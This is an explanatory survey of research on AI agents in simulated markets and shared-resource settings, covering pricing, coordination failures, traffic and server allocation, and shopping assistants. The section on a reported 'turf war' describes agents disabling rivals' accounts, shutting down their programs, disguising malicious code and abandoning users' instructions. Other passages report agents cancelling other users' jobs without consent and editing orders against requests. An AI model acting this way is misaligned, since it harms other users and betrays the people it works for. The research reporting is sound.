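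The simulated users see how well their peers are doing and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. They also copy quite randomly, adopting the setup of an equally successful peer half the time and that of a peer with the largest possible advantage only 73 percent of the time. The numbers change with the strength of selection, but large groups remained riskier when Willis and colleagues varied it.

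### Selection without selfish agents

Selection can also make agents worse at serving their customers, even if the agents don't know they are competing. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had 20 agents answer one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. They started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but each token an agent produced cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new one that got a reworded version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents were not told how the market paid, had no memory and got no feedback.

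Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent where mistakes were expensive and fell from 37 to 10 percent where text tokens were expensive. In the second market, the average answer also shrank from 309 text tokens to 160. An agent using 309 would go bankrupt in its fifth round, so long calculations soon disappeared. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random as a control, accuracy went from 38 to 67 percent. This change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone did not cause the fall in accuracy.

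No customer would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, but a user who can't read Portuguese might well keep paying for a bad translation of a lease, and the cheapest agent would then look like the best one. This failure differs from the decline of the sharers because Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never dealt with each other, so there was no conflict between users. The agents served their customers badly because the market rewarded it.

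### Why an agent might refuse a better service

Real agents also choose whom to trade with, and whether to trade at all or do the work themselves. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models this choice in an economy with a fixed amount of money. Every agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own services and on those of the others. The money an agent spends on itself stays with it, and the rest moves to the agents it buys from. The next period's distribution of wealth therefore depends only on the present distribution and the spending fractions, which makes it a Markov chain. If money can eventually get from any agent to any other, each agent's share of the wealth has a definite long-run average. Each agent tries to maximise its long-run utility per period.

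Take Ines's and Tom's agents. A dollar gives Ines's agent utility a if it does the work itself and b if it buys from Tom's agent. It spends a fraction p of its money with Tom's agent, which spends a fraction q of its own with Ines's. Let W be the long-run share of all money that Ines's agent holds. Payments in the two directions must then be equal, so pW = q(1 − W), which gives W = q/(p + q). Its long-run utility is its wealth times what it gets per dollar:

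V = q/(p + q) × [a + p(b − a)].

A larger p means more utility per dollar but fewer dollars to spend. The derivative of V with respect to p has the same sign as q(b − a) − a. Buying more from Tom's agent therefore pays only if q(b − a) is greater than a. Since q can't be more than 1, this is impossible unless b is greater than 2a, and at exactly 2a the agent is at best indifferent. The same reasoning applies to Tom's agent. **Trade can therefore occur in equilibrium only if each side gets at least twice as much from a dollar spent with the other as from a dollar spent on itself.**

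The factor of two comes from the money an agent gives up when it buys. Suppose Tom's agent spends all its money buying from Ines's agent. If Ines's agent buys nothing in return, it ends up with all the money and gets *a* per period. If it also spends everything, it has half the money and gets *b*/2 per period, which is better only if *b* exceeds 2*a*.

Suppose each agent gets 1 from a dollar of its own work and 1.8 from a dollar of the other's. Full trade gives each agent 0.9 per period, compared with 0.5 if they split the money and never trade. But an agent that stops buying gets 1 and leaves its partner with nothing, so both stop. This is a social dilemma again, although neither agent does careless work or withholds a skill. If the other's work is worth 3 instead of 1.8, full trade gives each agent 1.5 and is stable. Never trading is still an equilibrium, because money spent with a partner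 that buys nothing doesn't come back.

With more agents, it matters who an agent's customers are. Suppose three agents get nothing from their own work, and each spends all its money with the next in a ring. Each has a third of the money, but any of them can raise its share to a half by buying from its own customer instead. The ring is therefore not an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium if each agent splits its purchases equally between the other two. In another of Cai and colleagues' examples, one supplier offers an agent 9.8 units of utility per dollar and spends 1 percent of its money with that agent. A second supplier offers 1 unit and spends 50 percent. The agent does best by buying only from the second, but the margin is very small. Working through the long-run distribution gives about 0.274 against 0.271, and the choice would reverse if the first supplier offered 10 units.

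The paper's title comes from an example with two powerful agents and two weak ones. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either powerful agent than from either weak one. The two groups do not trade with each other in any equilibrium, so the powerful agents contribute nothing to the weak ones.

### The AI seller that keeps the money

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to agents that discount the future. In its example, two people and an AI seller share one unit of money. Whoever has it chooses what to buy, and the seller receives it. The table shows the buyer's payoff from each purchase.

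| Buyer | Buys from the AI seller | Buys from a person |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 5 |
| Second person | 80 | 100 |
| AI seller | 1,000 (from itself) | 30 |

The AI seller always does best by buying from itself, so it never gives the money back. If the first person buys from it, they get 100 once and nothing afterwards. If the two people buy only from each other, the first person gets 5 in every second period. With a discount factor γ (gamma), the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, this is worth 5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + …, or 5/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 100 if γ is above about 0.975. At γ = 0.98, buying from the other person is worth 126, and avoiding the AI seller is an equilibrium. At γ = 0.97, it is worth only 85, so the first person should buy from the AI seller.

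The second person loses nothing by avoiding the AI, since 100 is already more than 80. The boycott therefore depends only on whether the first person is patient enough to prefer a long series of 5s to an immediate 100.

The result also depends on the money supply being fixed. If the first person receives a new wage every period, today's purchase no longer determines whether they will have money to spend tomorrow, and the AI's offer is better. Cai and colleagues leave a growing money supply to future work.

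The assumption that the AI buys only from itself is just as important. A real AI service has to pay for electricity, chips and staff, and its owners spend their profits. Suppose money paid to the AI returns to the first person two periods later with probability s. Buying from the AI is then worth 100/(1 − sγ²). At γ = 0.98, buying from the AI becomes the better choice when s is 22 percent, while at γ = 0.99 it takes 61 percent. The doubling rule has the same weakness. If Ines's agent had to pay Tom's agent for the computing it uses in its own work, that money would leave too, and any b greater than a would justify buying from Tom's agent.

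Prices can't adjust either, because the utility from a dollar is fixed. In ordinary trade theory, a seller who is worse at everything can still find buyers by charging less for whatever it is least bad at. In the example with two powerful and two weak agents, this can't happen because the weak ones are assumed to be always worse value. These models are therefore weak evidence about whether advanced AI will be useful to people in general. They better fit a closed marketplace with a fixed stock of its own tokens, where an agent that earns without spending can deplete the others' holdings.

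### A labour market with prices and reputations

Prices do move in AI-Work, the simulated labour market mentioned earlier. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar built it around two problems that any employer has (*Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, 2025). Clients can't see how able an agent is before they hire it, so good agents may go unrecognised (adverse selection). They also can't see how the agent does the job, so it may cut corners (moral hazard). Reputation, the record of an agent's past results, is supposed to reduce both problems.

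In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains a skill. Clients see only the agent's price and its reputation for that type of work, which gives recent results more weight. A matching program weighs price against reputation and assigns the jobs. The main experiment ran eight language models against two simple programs for 100 rounds, each with 16 jobs of four types. No agent could do more than three jobs at once, so six of the ten could take all the work. Chiu and colleagues measured earnings, market share and rank, averaged over ten runs.

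GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, with 727 dollars, or 15 percent of all earnings, followed by GPT-5 with 703 dollars. Llama 4 Maverick earned only 212 dollars. A program that stuck to one skill and always bid 10 percent below the client's budget earned 375 dollars.

Agents that specialised more also earned more in a further experiment, in which all the language-model agents ran GPT-5. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead earned 634 dollars on average, against 537 and 419 for agents with two common kinds of reasoning prompt. They trained less often than the others but concentrated more on particular skills. When Chiu and colleagues tested the three instructions separately, self-assessment helped most, and the instruction to plan had little or no effect.

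The market's rules changed what the agents did. When everyone could see the winning bids, the agents undercut each other, which lowered prices, and they trained less than under sealed bidding. They also trained less for a flat fee than when their pay depended on performance, which left clients with less value. In simulations with simpler agents, letting each agent take on more jobs at once concentrated the work among agents with high reputations, while a greater variety of jobs spread it out.

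Chiu and colleagues ran simulations with 50 agents that acted at random, and the market still resembled human economies, for example in having fewer vacancies when unemployment was high. The resemblance therefore comes from how the market matches agents to jobs, not from the agents' reasoning. The paper also covers moral hazard less fully than the description suggests, because agents choose whether to bid or train, which jobs to seek and what to charge, but have no separate option to do a job carelessly. Flat fees reduced the agents' investment in skills, which is a different problem from the careless translation of Tom's lease.

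### Does trade arise without a market?

AI-Work supplies a ready-made market. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents that could work, vote and transfer resources would form economic relations without being told to trade. They ran 24 separate worlds for up to 25 days, each with six initially identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 per day and 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units, and only verified solutions created new energy.

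In a separate world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages and held elections but transferred nothing to each other. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers totalling 135 units. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang found 20 loans that the borrower repaid within a day. They counted a promise or loan only if the system's records matched what the agents had said.

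The comparison suggests that agents need something to produce before they start trading, but it includes only one world without production. The agents there still had energy when they ran out of model calls, so they may have had no reason to ask for help. The economies with puzzles weren't thriving either. In the main comparison, the agents created 944 units of energy by solving 62 puzzles but used about 1,468 on 18,349 model calls, and the average agent lasted 11 days. Mutual aid among agents that are running out of resources is very different from a market in which people's agents trade for profit.

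The better-controlled result concerns the leader's power to assign work. In half of the 12 worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided who got which puzzle. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined access to work with remaining energy. Inequality was 0.085 higher when the leader had control, which just met the statistical threshold they had set in advance. But those worlds also had fewer days without assigned work, and the longest periods of exclusion were shorter.

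In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. The agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered, and they stopped rescuing each other. They still competed for the puzzles, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work in return for support. Leaving out the instruction to survive made little difference as long as agents without energy still dropped out. For agents with their own budgets, the consequences of running out seem to matter more than how the prompt describes them.

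### What copying does to a market for skills

Unlike a puzzle, which can go to only one agent, a skill can be sold to every agent, and each buyer can resell it. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) analyses how resale affects the price. Suppose Ines's agent has a skill that is worth 1 to each of two buyers, and that bargaining splits the gain from a sale equally. If buyers can't resell, each pays 1/2 and Ines earns 1 in total. If they can, her first customer competes with her to supply the second, and the second buyer's price falls almost to zero when the agents can meet often.

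Both buyers can anticipate this, so each would rather buy second. Ines's agent can still get 1/2 from one of them by refusing to deal with the other until that one has paid, but it can do this only once. Even with a hundred buyers, it can't earn more than the skill is worth to one buyer. If the skill costs 5 to develop, nobody will develop it for sale, although it would be worth 100 to the buyers together. After the first sale there is little exclusivity left to lose, so the obstacle to sharing described earlier no longer keeps further copies from spreading. The problem is now that the maker has too little reason to create the skill.

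Ali and colleagues propose that the seller collect the money before releasing the skill. With two buyers, the seller first offers one voucher, which they call a token, that has no value of its own and isn't used for payment elsewhere. The buyer who doesn't get the voucher has to buy the skill first, at a price of 1/2, after which the other can have it almost free. Buyers will therefore pay for the voucher to avoid going first, and the seller ends up with about as much as if resale were impossible. This requires no contract, but the seller has to know who the buyers are and keep the skill secret until all have paid. Ines could avoid resale more simply by selling translations and keeping the skill.

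When copies can also work, it matters whether a copy counts as a new business. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) ran the same simulation under three sets of rules. Sixteen suppliers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 prepaid tasks. Only four tasks could run at a time.

- **New supplier.** Each copy owns its skill, takes on its own tasks and keeps the payment. The market has 40 participants.
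- **Licensed capacity.** The original supplier owns the copy and receives the payment. A temporary worker without an account does each task and then disappears. There are 24 participants and, over the whole run, 64 temporary workers.
- **Split position.** The copy becomes a successor of the original and inherits its commitments but not its money. Original and copy share the duty to do a task, and whichever does it gets paid. There are again 40 participants.

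All 64 tasks had identical results under the three sets of rules, including routes and completion times. Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation shows nothing about efficiency or incentives, but the rules would probably affect both. If copies are new suppliers, sixteen competitors become thirty-two, which should push prices down, though customers would have to judge newcomers that have no track record. Licensing keeps the number of owners at sixteen and lets a successful one take on more work, which led to concentration in AI-Work. It also makes a worker that has no money and soon ceases to exist responsible for doing the task. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it didn't test who would compensate a customer for a bad job.

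## Separate agents sharing one budget, calendar or road

Agents can interfere with each other without trading anything. Suppose Ines and Tom work in the same office and their agents pay for computing from one account. Money that Tom's agent spends is no longer available to Ines's. The office could instead have a single agent handle both users' requests. If two separate agents achieve less than that single agent would, experiments suggest that other causes often matter more than self-interest, even though each agent looks after only one user.

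In 2024, Piatti, Jin and colleagues ran an early test with GovSim, a simulated society of language-model agents that lived off a shared resource and struggled to keep it from running out. They measured game payoffs, whereas some recent experiments measure whether users get their work done.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares three arrangements. A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request. In a communicating team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. A silent team is the same, except that the agents cannot message each other. The study has 77 scenarios in four environments and uses up to five models in each: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two GPT models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Qwen3.8-max.

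In 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight on one computing budget. In one of these, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million text tokens, but the budget covers only 100 million. The agents have to infer how important a job is from the deadlines and consequences their users mention. In three other scenarios, four programmers each want a fix tested and merged into a shared code base before a release, but the testing machines can't test all four fixes in time.

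Another 24 scenarios take place in a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move somebody's routine appointment and rebook that person. The last 25 involve a shared food order or a group booking in which one user has a special request. In one, a man with coeliac disease asks his colleagues not to spend the shared budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes will do. If they honour his request, dinner for four costs $91.90, and the limit is $92.

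The table compares coordinators with communicating teams for the two models that ran in all four environments.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged fixes, relative to the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
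| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group orders | Orders and bookings that honour the request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did far worse on the computing budget (7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5) and rarely honoured the special request in a group order.

A higher group score isn't better for every user. In the merge-queue scenario with a single testing machine, the best plan leaves out the fourth programmer's fix. That programmer might well prefer a personal agent that gets the fix in first. A coordinator also has to see everyone's requests, which may be acceptable among colleagues but less so among strangers.

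### Why the teams did worse

When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also started later and used more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Of these three factors, unfinished work was most strongly associated with their lower scores.

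The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. One likely reason is that somebody had to cut jobs when demand was far above the budget. A higher score doesn't help the user whose job was cancelled, but the pattern suggests that selfishness was not the teams' main problem. The correlation doesn't prove that the cancellations raised the score.

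In the merge queue, the agents were told to land the most valuable set of fixes and let the least critical one slip, but they had no common ranking because each agent heard only its own user explain why a fix mattered. Teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first in 19 to 49 percent of cases, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the coordinator.

In half of the clinic scenarios, the relevant facts were also scattered across different calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. Later his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. Together, the two calls mean that he needs the test today, but they reach different agents. When the facts were scattered, GPT-5.6-sol's coordinator succeeded 93 percent of the time and its team 57 percent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call,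 the coordinator succeeded 97 percent of the time and the team 93 percent.

This doesn't explain Opus 5's results, since its team trailed by 12 points even when the facts came in one call. In 80 percent of the cases with scattered facts that it missed, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Opus 5's agents most often booked an urgent patient on a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, advice or the emergency department. These agents failed their users by deferring too much to the existing calendar rather than by acting selfishly.

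Messages didn't help much in the clinic either. Silent teams did at least as well as communicating teams for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, where they were 3 points behind. For Opus 5, the silent team was clearly ahead, 81 percent to 70. This doesn't contradict the result from the computing environment, because silent agents in the clinic could still read and write shared patient notes, which the computing environment didn't have.

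The group orders failed partly because of timing. In at least 94 percent of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request. But the request had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67 percent, because the system delivered messages between turns and the agent confirmed the order before the message arrived. Agents also edited orders against the user's request in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that either behavior caused the failures. They used Opus 5, one of the tested models, to identify the unsupported claims and didn't check its results against human judgment.

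### Which fixes worked

On the computing budget, adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. It worked both when only the lead could change jobs and when the lead only gave advice. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But all the leads were also told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. Some of the lead's advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions.

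A lead without guidance lowered scores in the merge queue. With one testing machine, the score fell from 65 to 38 percent for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 percent for Sonnet 5. Telling all agents the release manager's order of priority, with no lead, raised Opus 5's team to 97 percent. Sonnet 5's team reached only 67 percent that way, but 95 percent when the last agent in the order was also told to stand down. These variants had about five runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with strict self-interest, because an agent that gives no weight to other users' payoffs has no reason to give up its own user's place.

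In the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents not to put off urgent patients by offering alternatives, to act on facts they heard from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71 to 95 percent for the Opus 5 team and from 65 to 92 percent for the Sonnet 5 team. Both teams then beat their coordinators, which had not received the extra instructions. The original comparison also somewhat favored the coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues had selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle.

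For group orders, written house rules against editing other people's items and ordering too early raised the success rate from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5. But more than 90 percent of the harmful edits to other users' items still came before any message from the user's agent. A technical block was more effective against premature orders. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a system that refused an order while the agent had unread messages. The request survived in 73 percent of Opus 5's runs and 62 percent of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they repeated the same runs unchanged. Letting only a lead place the order was no better than repeating the runs unchanged.

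### Similar agents on the same road

Separate agents can also clash because they are too similar. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of a language model agreed 72 percent of the time and two people 31 percent. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still agreed 27 percent of the time and the people only 4 percent. The models often described the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Pairing different models or giving them different personas reduced agreement in both tasks. Similar agents would therefore find it easier to pull over to the same side for an ambulance, but harder to spread out across different roads.

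Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. If n agents take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Each agent knew its own recent travel times. When a daily broadcast named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips took 64 minutes on average. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road.

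About 96 percent of the agents now crowded onto one road. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues analysed, most of the agents' explanations mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion. The jam lasted all 100 days of the extended runs, even though the agents kept experiencing it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, so the jam is not a Nash equilibrium. Agents that pursued their own interest more competently would have reduced it.

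People handled the same game much better. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the broadcast and others usually avoided the road it named, which may have kept the roads balanced. In mixed groups, people learned to take the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. If users bore their agents' delays, people who chose their own road would gain at the expense of those who delegated the choice.

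The warning's effect varies between models. It added only about 3 minutes for groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini also did better with reasoning switched on, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, stayed at about 92 minutes even without the warning. All the prompts included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged agents to outguess each other.

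Giving agents different information reduced the congestion. In groups of 20 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, trips took 71 minutes when all agents got yesterday's travel times, 95 when all got the warning, and 65 when 15 got the travel times and 5 got the warning.

### Nine jobs and two servers

A simpler allocation problem shows why different information helps. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies agents that each have one job and must send it to server A or server B. Server A has recovered from a failure, but the status report still lists it as unavailable. In the main test, nine jobs remain with one round left. A can complete six jobs and B two. All nine agents receive the same correct evidence that A is working again.

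If m of the nine agents choose A and the rest choose B, the servers complete min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2) jobs. The maximum is eight jobs, reached when six or seven agents choose A. If all nine choose A, A completes six jobs and B is idle.

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending too many jobs to B and completing 4.9. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained did not solve the problem.

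Since the agents have identical prompts and can't communicate, each has the same probability p of choosing A. If they choose independently with p = 3/4, the number that choose A follows a binomial distribution.

| Agents choosing A | Probability | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.5% | 6 |
| 8 | 22.5% | 7 |
| 7 | 30.0% | 8 |
| 6 | 23.4% | 8 |
| 5 | 11.7% | 7 |
| 4 or fewer | 4.9% | 6 or fewer |

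The average is 7.40 jobs, and no other value of p gives noticeably more. Even at this p, the group completes all eight jobs only 53 percent of the time. A small p leaves A underused, a large p leaves B underused, and any value in between leaves the split to chance.

The same model can be used to estimate how many jobs are lost to selfishness. If the agents knew the capacities and the number of jobs, and each cared only about its own job, they would be in equilibrium at p = 0.81, where either server offers an 81 percent chance of success and the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. Compared with a planned allocation, choosing independently loses 0.60 of a job, and selfishness loses only another 0.11. The remaining 1.29 of the two lost jobs comes from every agent choosing A, which isn't in the agents' own interest. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there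 and is certain to succeed at B.

Suppose each agent gets a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if the number is below 3/4. If all nine get the same random number, they all choose A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise, completing 6 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5 jobs on average. With independent random numbers, the average is 7.40, as in the table. With nine evenly spaced numbers (1/18, 3/18 and so on up to 17/18), seven agents choose A and two choose B, so the group completes all eight jobs.

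Ezaki and colleagues ran a similar comparison, giving agents numbers without telling them how to use them. Sol completed 6.00 jobs without a number, 5.12 when the whole group had the same number and 7.25 when each agent had a different one. Gemini's figures were 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25. For each model, the proportion of agents choosing A was almost the same whether the numbers were common or different, so different numbers improved results by varying the choices within each group. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when the number was below 0.7, a rule it had not been given.

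Handing out random numbers doesn't work for every model, since Haiku ignored them and Luna almost did. When the prompt used each agent's number to assign it to a server, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. Crowding onto server A did no harm when only six jobs were left or when the agents had another round to finish.

A mediator that recommended A to seven agents and B to two would get all eight jobs done, and even selfish agents would have reason to comply. An agent at A would have a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B. An agent at B would be certain to succeed.

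### When only one user can win

Sometimes no division of the resource satisfies every agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, inspired by behaviour in a real deployment, in which three copies of a Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They had four hours and enough access to lock each other out.

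A "turf war" followed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's script would leave it alone.

Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts for each model. Most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or didn't end at all, whereas 98 percent of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. Some Mythos agents still locked the others out before negotiating. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended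 the sabotage, but two of the three users would have been left to discover that their agents had bargained away the task. The agents could have avoided both the sabotage and the abandoned instructions by asking their users as soon as the conflict became clear.

### Conflict of interest, miscoordination and inaction

The turf war is the clearest conflict of interest in these experiments, since the three instructions would have been incompatible even with perfect communication. Anthropic also describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They sent up to 30 requests a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma, because an agent that asks more often may get ahead of the others, but all lose if everyone does it. Cancelling another agent's job is also a conflict of interest, even when it raises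 the group's total, because one user loses so that another can gain.

The crowded road and the idle server were mainly coordination failures. The agents did compete for space, but many could have done better by moving, and a good assignment would have needed little or no enforcement. The dinner order that an agent confirmed before reading its messages was also mainly a coordination failure. The merge queue involved both a conflict of interest and a coordination failure. One programmer had to lose, but the teams lost further value because nobody had settled the merge order, and they recovered most of that value once they settled it.

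Inaction covers the agents that never touched the computing budget and those that sent urgent patients away. GPT-5.6-terra was an extreme case in the clinic. In 118 of its 120 silent-team runs, the system retired at least one agent for giving five empty replies in a row. Some patients then called back and got no answer. Making such agents less selfish would not help those patients, who needed an agent that tried harder for them. The reason agents stayed idle on the computing budget is less clear. They may have neglected their users, or each may have been waiting for the others to settle the priorities. The success of team leads fits both explanations, because a lead sets priorities and also tells the others what to do.

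These experiments may understate how much users' interests conflict in the wider economy. Apart from the turf war, most of the users were colleagues, patients of one clinic or friends on a trip, and some agents were instructed to give way. Businesses that compete for the same customer are unlikely to give their agents such instructions.

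## How sellers' agents compete through speed, false claims and prices

Businesses that compete for the same customer have a conflict of interest, because only one of them gets the sale. How they compete depends on how the customer's agent chooses. If Ines's agent compares offers carefully, a seller needs a better service or a lower price to win. If it takes the first offer or believes every advertisement, a seller can win more easily by replying first or making false claims.

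### Buying dinner through an agent

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which an assistant agent shops for each customer and a service agent sells for each business. The assistant searches a directory, messages businesses with questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. In one version, customers want one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant that also has one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. In another, they hire contractors. The larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses.

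Each assistant has to maximise its customer's utility, defined as

**utility = value × fit − price.**

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If a dish costs 11 dollars on average, its value is 22. Buying it for 10 dollars at a restaurant with the required outdoor seating gives a utility of 12. Buying it for 9 dollars at a restaurant without outdoor seating gives −9. A restaurant's description may not mention outdoor seating, so the assistant has to ask. Bansal and colleagues add up the customers' utilities to get consumer welfare, which leaves out the businesses' profits.

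The experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models as customers' assistants. In the easiest condition, where each assistant started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible consumer welfare. In a more realistic condition, the assistants wrote their own queries and paged through the results. All the proprietary models did worse, but they still beat a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities. The open model Qwen3-14B did badly in both conditions. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought from one business after another.

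When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the large restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants to talk to unsuitable businesses, one of which then makes the first proposal.

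### The advantage of answering first

Sellers' agents gain by answering first because the buyers' assistants seldom waited for a second proposal. Depending on the model and market, the assistants accepted the first of three proposals 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Most models did not similarly favor the business at the top of the search results, so the bias concerns the order in which proposals arrive.

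A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so the acceptance rates don't measure how much quality an assistant would give up for speed. The losses from longer lists suggest that it can be a lot, however.

Suppose three contractors earn 4 dollars per job and compete for 100 customers whose assistants are as biased toward the first offer as GPT-4.1. The contractor that always answers first earns 240 dollars, and the one that always answers last earns 53. The slowest contractor would therefore pay up to 187 dollars for software that put it first. But if all three buy faster software, one still answers first and one last, and customers only get their offers a few seconds sooner. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma. Cutting prices or hiring better workers would help the slowest contractor much less, because most assistants have already paid someone else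 by the time its offer arrives. A seller could also enter the market under several false identities to raise its chance of answering first.

These models are now more than a year old, and the later studies closest to this one examine related biases rather than repeating the test. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers post offers in a shared market. The first offer also influenced the opposite side's opening offers, although those agents were free to make offers far from it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the final price in negotiations between frontier models still depends strongly on the first proposal. Such anchoring makes going first valuable even when the other agent then bargains.

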